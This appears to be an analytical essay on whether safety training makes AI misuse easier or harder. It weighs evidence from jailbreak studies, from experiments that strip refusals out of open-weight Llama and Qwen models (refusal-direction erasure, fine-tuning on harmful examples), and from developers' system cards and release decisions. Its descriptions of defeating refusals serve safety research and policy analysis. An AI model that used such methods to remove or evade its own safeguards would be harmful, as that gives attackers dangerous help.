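The third premise is false for most people who use commercial models. West and Aydin acknowledge that customers usually can't access the internal states of the most popular models. Emulated disalignment requires the full word probabilities of both an aligned model and its base model, which companies rarely offer. But the premise holds for anyone who has an open-weight model, anyone who steals a model's weights, and the company that owns them.

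In FAR.AI's tests, the most heavily defended products were also the hardest to break. This doesn't settle whether better-aligned models are easier to turn, because those products have classifiers and other defences that can make up for fragile refusals. We can therefore infer little from the result about what would happen if someone stole the weights.

A fairer test would compare models that have no outer layers. Arditi and colleagues ran several attacks on two families of open-weight models that differed in how reliably they refused, which allows a rough version of this test. The figures are the share of 159 requests that produced a harmful answer, across three sizes of model.

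| Test | Llama 2 | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 0–0.5% | 7–9.5% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 0–0.6% | 28–42% |
| Refusal direction erased, usual system prompt | 4–23% | 78–84% |
| Refusal direction erased, no system prompt | 61–80% | 75–79% |

Llama 2 refused plain requests more reliably than Qwen and was also far harder to jailbreak, the opposite of what the paradox predicts for attacks through the prompt. Erasing the refusal direction and dropping the safety instructions from its system prompt together removed most of that advantage. Even then, Llama 2 was no easier to turn than Qwen overall. Outer layers such as the system prompt can therefore hide a model's fragility, but in this comparison the better-aligned family wasn't more fragile. The families differ in many other ways, and both are now old.

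### An experiment that could decide it

To settle the question, researchers would have to vary only the strength of alignment and measure how hard it is to reverse. They could give each of eight copies of one helpful-only model a different amount of the same safety training, repeating each run several times to allow for chance. After checking that the copies were equally capable, they would attack each one in the same ways and record how many attempts, training examples and dollars it took to get accurate help with harmful requests.

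A helpful-only model already complies with harmful requests, so turning it to ordinary misuse takes no effort, and alignment can't make that any easier. For ordinary misuse, then, the paradox can only be true if the effort required rises with the first safety training and later falls as training continues. But someone might instead want a model with bad aims of its own, such as one that slips propaganda into its answers without being asked. A helpful-only model doesn't do that by default, so alignment could in principle make this kind of turning easier from the start of safety training.

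Zhou and colleagues varied strength in this way, but they used a single method of reversal and measured how harmful the reversed models were. Two other groups, Ji and colleagues and Huang and colleagues, measured how fast safety disappeared and disagreed about whether longer training made the loss worse. All three studies used small models and checked whether answers were unsafe, but not whether they were correct. A large developer could run a better test, since it already trains helpful-only versions and can switch off its classifiers.

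If reversal kept getting harder as safety training increased, the second premise would be wrong in practice over that range. If the difficulty peaked and then fell, developers would have a reason to stop adding the same kind of examples at the peak and work instead on more varied ones, or on protecting the weights.

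## Whether failed safeguards are evidence that alignment facilitates misuse

Safety training has failed at every major developer, but these failures alone don't show that alignment makes misuse easier. Controlled experiments on alignment and misuse are rare and mostly use small models, while examples of broken safeguards are plentiful, so people may treat the failures as evidence instead.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue at length that alignment can make misuse easier, but they do not infer this from failed safeguards. They note that AI companies have tried hard to prevent misuse and that none has succeeded, and they conclude that prevention seems very hard. They add that a technique's failure to prevent misuse "does not yet imply" that it facilitates misuse, so they argue for that separately, based on what the techniques do, such as making systems more helpful and easier to control.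 West and Aydin's paradox also depends on how models distinguish good behaviour from bad, not on the number of jailbreaks.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's argument does draw on the failures later, when they worry that alignment might only partly work, producing a system that follows instructions well enough to carry out a person's plans but does not reliably resist bad ones. Broken safeguards are evidence that this resistance is weak. This is a much better argument than inferring directly from broken safeguards that alignment facilitates misuse, but it needs separate evidence that alignment made the system more useful to attackers.

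### Failing to prevent misuse and causing it

A vaccine's failure to protect a tenth of the people who receive it doesn't show that it caused their infections. Researchers would test whether it caused any by comparing vaccinated people with similar unvaccinated people.

A tester who sees only a safety-trained model's failures can't tell whether the training reduced misuse or increased it. Suppose the model helps with 30 out of 1,000 harmful requests. If it would have helped with 950 without safety training, the training prevented 920 cases of misuse. If it would have helped with only 10, the training caused 20.

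Safety training could cause misuse in a few ways. It might sharpen a distinction that attackers can reverse, or lead a developer to release a model it would otherwise have withheld. If "alignment" also includes teaching the model to follow instructions, it could also help attackers directly. A successful jailbreak is poor evidence for any of these, because jailbreaks would also succeed if safety training were merely imperfect.

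### What Bayes' rule gives

Under Bayes' rule, how much a piece of evidence should change someone's confidence in a claim depends on how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose someone is initially 30 percent confident that alignment facilitates misuse and 70 percent confident that it reduces misuse imperfectly. Suppose also that testers would break a developer's safeguards with probability 0.98 if alignment facilitates misuse and 0.95 if it reduces misuse imperfectly. These figures are invented, but it is reasonable for the last two to be high, because any imperfect safeguard will probably fail at some point when testers send it hundreds of thousands of messages, as they did in Gray Swan's November contest.

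In 1,000 imaginary cases that fit these figures, the claim is true in 300, and testers break the safeguards in 294 of those. The alternative is true in 700, and testers break the safeguards in 665. The claim is therefore true in 294 of the 959 cases with broken safeguards, or about 31 percent. The failure has raised the person's confidence in the claim by less than one percentage point.

More failures add only a little evidence. Five independent failures would raise the figure to about 33 percent, but failures at different developers are not fully independent.

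Even if 0.95 is too high, it would have to fall to about 0.42 for a failure to raise the probability that alignment facilitates misuse from 30 percent to even odds. A failure would then be 2.3 times as likely if alignment facilitates misuse (0.98) as if it doesn't (0.42). But at 0.42, a helpful but imperfect safeguard would have a better than even chance of never failing, which is hard to believe given how many people attack these products.

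The same failures can be much better evidence that misuse is hard to prevent. A break in a careful developer's product might triple the odds of this, because such breaks would be less common if prevention were manageable. But they would not be much less common if safety training were imperfect but useful than if it were harmful.

A good experiment that tests one model before and after safety training could provide stronger evidence than years of jailbreak reports. Suppose the probability that attackers get less help after training is 0.2 if alignment facilitates misuse and 0.9 if it doesn't. If attackers do get less help, confidence that alignment facilitates misuse would fall from 30 percent to about 9 percent. If they don't, it would rise from 30 percent to about 77 percent.

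### When refusals no longer make up for helpfulness

Safeguard failure is one step in the better argument that alignment facilitates misuse. Training a model to follow instructions makes it more useful to everyone, including attackers, as the InstructGPT experiments found. Refusal training is supposed to cancel the benefit to attackers, but those who can get past the refusals keep some of it.

Whether attackers end up better off than with the base model depends on how often the refusals fail. Suppose a base model completes 5 percent of the harmful tasks that attackers give it, mostly because it is awkward to use. A helpful-only version completes 60 percent. The developer then trains it to refuse, but a share q of the attackers' tasks still gets through. If the model does those tasks as well as before, attackers complete 60 percent × q of their tasks. That is more than the base model's 5 percent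 once q is above 5/60, or about 8 percent.

If q is 2 percent, attackers complete 1.2 percent of their tasks, and training as a whole has reduced misuse. If q is 20 percent, they complete 12 percent, and training has more than doubled misuse. Safeguards have failed in both cases, so a report that a model "was jailbroken" shows only that q is above zero. Whether training has reduced or increased misuse depends on how large q is.

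It also matters whether q is measured per try or per task. If 1 percent of tries get past refusals and the tries are independent, an attacker who makes nine tries at each task will get about 8.6 percent of tasks through, which is already above the break-even point. A fair comparison would allow the same number of tries with the base model.

The same training can also reduce misuse by novices and increase misuse by experts. A novice might complete 1 percent of tasks with a base model and get past the trained model's refusals 1 percent of the time. Even if the trained model then completed 60 percent of tasks, as it would for an expert, the novice would complete only 0.6 percent overall. An expert who can steer a base model through 15 percent of tasks and gets past half of the trained model's refusals would complete 30 percent.

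#### Choosing the baseline

All this assumes that the developer would otherwise have released the base model, which is rarely the actual alternative. The table keeps the invented figures, sets q at 10 percent and varies the alternative. Attackers have no other tools except in the last row, where they turn to an open-weight model whenever the new model refuses.

| What would have happened instead | Tasks completed in that case | Tasks completed with the safety-trained model | When the safety-trained model increases misuse |
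|---|---|---|---|
| The developer releases the base model | 5% | 6% | When q is above about 8% |
| The developer releases nothing | 0% | 6% | Whenever q is above zero |
| The developer releases the helpful-only model | 60% | 6% | Never |
| The developer releases nothing, but an open-weight model can do 40% of the tasks | 40% | 42% | Whenever q is above zero, by 20 points at most |

With the same safeguards, the release makes the misuse problem slightly worse, much worse or far better, depending on the row. People who disagree about whether safety training "works" may be thinking of different rows. A critic of a release compares it with no release, while a safety researcher usually compares the finished model with the helpful-only one.

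Only the third row isolates refusal training, and in that comparison it can't increase misuse unless it has some side effect, such as making the model easier to redirect toward harmful ends. The first row measures the combined effect of instruction-following and refusals. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's argument is mostly about that combination, so evidence that refusals reduce misuse does not refute it.

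The 5 percent figure for the base model may also be too low for simple requests. In Qi and colleagues' study of shallow refusals, a Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 69 percent of harmful requests. A harmful answer is not necessarily a useful one, but if a base model could complete 30 percent of attackers' tasks, refusals would have to fail half the time before the finished model was more useful to attackers.

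### One model with and without safety training

Most real comparisons correspond to the third row. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) describes free software that strips the refusals from an open-weight model and tests the model before and after. The researchers, at FAR.AI, tried it on Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion.

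One of their methods retrained the model on just 51 harmful requests with compliant answers. Another erased the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues had found. The researchers then measured willingness and knowledge separately:

- For willingness, they asked 1,111 harmful questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and an AI grader judged whether the model complied.
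- For knowledge, they used nearly 4,000 harmless multiple-choice questions on related science and computing. They took whichever letter the model considered most likely as its answer, so a model that wanted to refuse still got a score.

The original Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5 percent of the questions about biological weapons, while versions with their refusals removed complied with up to 95 percent. Removing the refusals barely changed scores on the biology questions, which ranged from about 55 percent for the smallest model to 85 percent for the largest. The safety training had made the models refuse requests but had not removed the information needed to answer them.

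Dombrowski and colleagues estimated how dangerous each model was in practice by multiplying its accuracy by its compliance rate. A model with 85 percent accuracy would score about 0.04 if it complied 5 percent of the time and about 0.81 if it complied 95 percent of the time. They called the difference the safety gap. It grew with model size, because larger models knew more but, with one exception, refused about as reliably as small ones.

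Multiplying the scores makes weak models look more dangerous than they are. A model that knew nothing and guessed among four options would still score 0.25 if it always complied. The researchers also warn that a model may be worse at dangerous questions than at the harmless ones they used to measure knowledge. Retraining typically lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, though erasing the refusal direction hardly affected their quality.

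So refusal training greatly reduced the help these models gave on plain requests. This counts against the idea that refusal training itself causes misuse. But a model stripped of its refusal training still has all its training in following instructions, so the experiment doesn't show whether the two kinds of training together are worse than a base model.

For open-weight models, it probably is worse. An attacker who has the weights can raise q almost to 1, and in the invented example would then complete about 57 percent of tasks instead of 5 percent. Releasing only the base model would not reliably prevent this, because an attacker can also teach a base model to follow instructions. That takes more work than removing refusals, but far less than training a model from scratch.

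#### Developers' own tests

Developers make similar comparisons with models whose weights they keep secret. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 describes a test in which helpful-only models ran simulated social media campaigns lasting several weeks. One campaign tried to discourage people from voting for a candidate, and the other tried to inflame social divisions. The model had to get phone numbers and email addresses for fake accounts, and to keep going when the simulated platforms banned them. Each score is the median of eight attempts at the hardest level, out of 32 points.

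| Helpful-only version of | Voter suppression | Social division |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21.0 | 24.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |

The fully trained versions refused to take part. Anthropic thought even the helpful-only Opus 5 would need a lot of human direction to run a real campaign. By September, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored in a range that Anthropic associates with harmful manipulation. Anthropic called that result inconclusive, partly because the test had become too easy and the targets were simulated.

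It is easier for models to refuse every time when a request is this obviously malicious. The same models refuse less often on a wider range of tasks. The next table gives the share of malicious tasks that fully trained models did not refuse when tested without classifiers or jailbreaks. The coding figures come from 61 requests, such as one for help with malware, each repeated ten times. The computer-use figures come from 112 tasks, such as collecting people's data without permission.

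| Model | Coding | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 11.0% | 6.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 7.6% | 15.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9.8% | 14.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.6% | 18.3% |

Six of the eight figures are above the invented example's break-even point of about 8 percent. This suggests that, without outer layers, q is large enough to make the comparison with a base model a serious question. It does not prove that Anthropic's training has increased misuse, because nobody has measured the example's other two numbers for these models, and a model that starts a task may not complete it.

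The outer layers make a considerable difference. An outside partner tested Fable 5 with its classifiers on, asking for help with planning cyberattacks, developing exploits and evading defences. According to Anthropic, the model complied with none of the single-message requests, even when the tester added any of 30 public jailbreak techniques. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that Fable 5 performs about as well on hacking tests as Opus 4.8, its fallback model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete these high-risk requests. An attacker whom the classifiers catch therefore gains almost nothing from Fable 5, since Opus 4.8 was already on sale.

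A comparison with the base model is missing. Anthropic has a base version, a helpful-only version and a fully trained version of each model, and it can run the fully trained version with or without classifiers. Testing all four configurations on the same harmful tasks would provide every number in the break-even calculation. Testers would need to prompt the base model carefully, as a skilled attacker would, or they would mostly be measuring how awkward it is to use.

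### False assurance

Safeguards could also increase misuse by changing what developers decide to release. A company that believes its safeguards work may sell a model it would otherwise have kept back. If the company is wrong, attackers gain abilities they would not have had. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung mention this possibility in a footnote but set it aside because it depends on different considerations from the rest of their argument.

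Safeguards increase misuse overall if q is greater than w, the chance that the developer would have released the model anyway without refusals or other safeguards. In the invented example, attackers would complete an average of 60 percent × w of their tasks without safeguards. With safeguards, release is certain and they complete 60 percent × q. The same rule holds if attackers can fall back on a weaker open-weight model, but the difference between the two cases is smaller.

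If a reckless company would release the model regardless, w is close to 1 and even poor safeguards help. But w is close to zero for a cautious company that would have waited, so its safeguards help only if they are extremely good. False assurance is therefore mostly a danger at the more careful developers.

#### Releases that depended on safeguards

Anthropic is the clearest case of a developer releasing a model because it trusted its safeguards. In April 2026, it gave its first Mythos-class model only to a limited group of cyber defenders and makers of critical software. It said it hoped to offer such abilities to everyone once it had safeguards "strong enough to reliably prevent misuse". In June it judged the safeguards robust enough and released Fable 5, and it said it would have waited without them. The company thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced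 attackers.

OpenAI followed a similar path with Astra. In August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", a threshold for hacking ability in OpenAI's safety policy. A model can meet this threshold by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI released Astra broadly on September 3, and its *Safety overview* (2026) explained that the company had significantly strengthened its protections because of the rating.

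These decisions show that safeguards lead to releases, but not that the assurance was false. Anthropic did not promise perfect safeguards at launch, and it disclosed that AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak during brief testing. It said it aimed to make jailbreaks slow and costly enough that it could catch attackers before they used one widely. When the government objected to the Amazon bypass, Anthropic argued that its layers of defence made Fable's risks comparable to those of models already on the market. For the assurance to be false, that belief would have to be wrong, and the bypass is weak evidence against it because other models could find the same flaws.

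OpenAI also showed some caution. According to Mathrubhumi (2026), it delayed public access to Astra until it had added new containment measures internally. Before the launch, OpenAI promised to be open about the remaining risks. A company that plans for some failures is less likely to overestimate its safeguards than one that treats refusals as a solution.

It is also uncertain how much waiting would have achieved. If Anthropic had held Fable 5 back, attackers might have got similar abilities from a rival or an open-weight model within months. In that case, false assurance would only have made the harm happen sooner.

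#### Open-weight models tested with their refusals on

The best evidence of false assurance concerns open-weight models. Dombrowski and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that developers typically tested only the finished, safety-trained version before release. Meta said it had assessed its Llama models for chemical, biological and nuclear risks but did not publish its methods or results. Alibaba published a short safety evaluation for Qwen 2.5, and DeepSeek published none for R1. As far as the researchers could tell, neither Meta nor Alibaba had tried to remove the models' refusals before testing them.

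Such a test can be badly misleading. In the safety-gap experiments, the larger Llama models were clearly more dangerous than the smaller ones once their refusals were removed. With the refusals in place, most of the models had danger scores below 0.05 at every size, so a developer that looked only at those scores would have concluded that its largest model was about as safe to publish as its smallest.

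This kind of mistake is also harder to correct than one about a hosted product, because Meta can't withdraw Llama the way Anthropic withdrew Fable 5.
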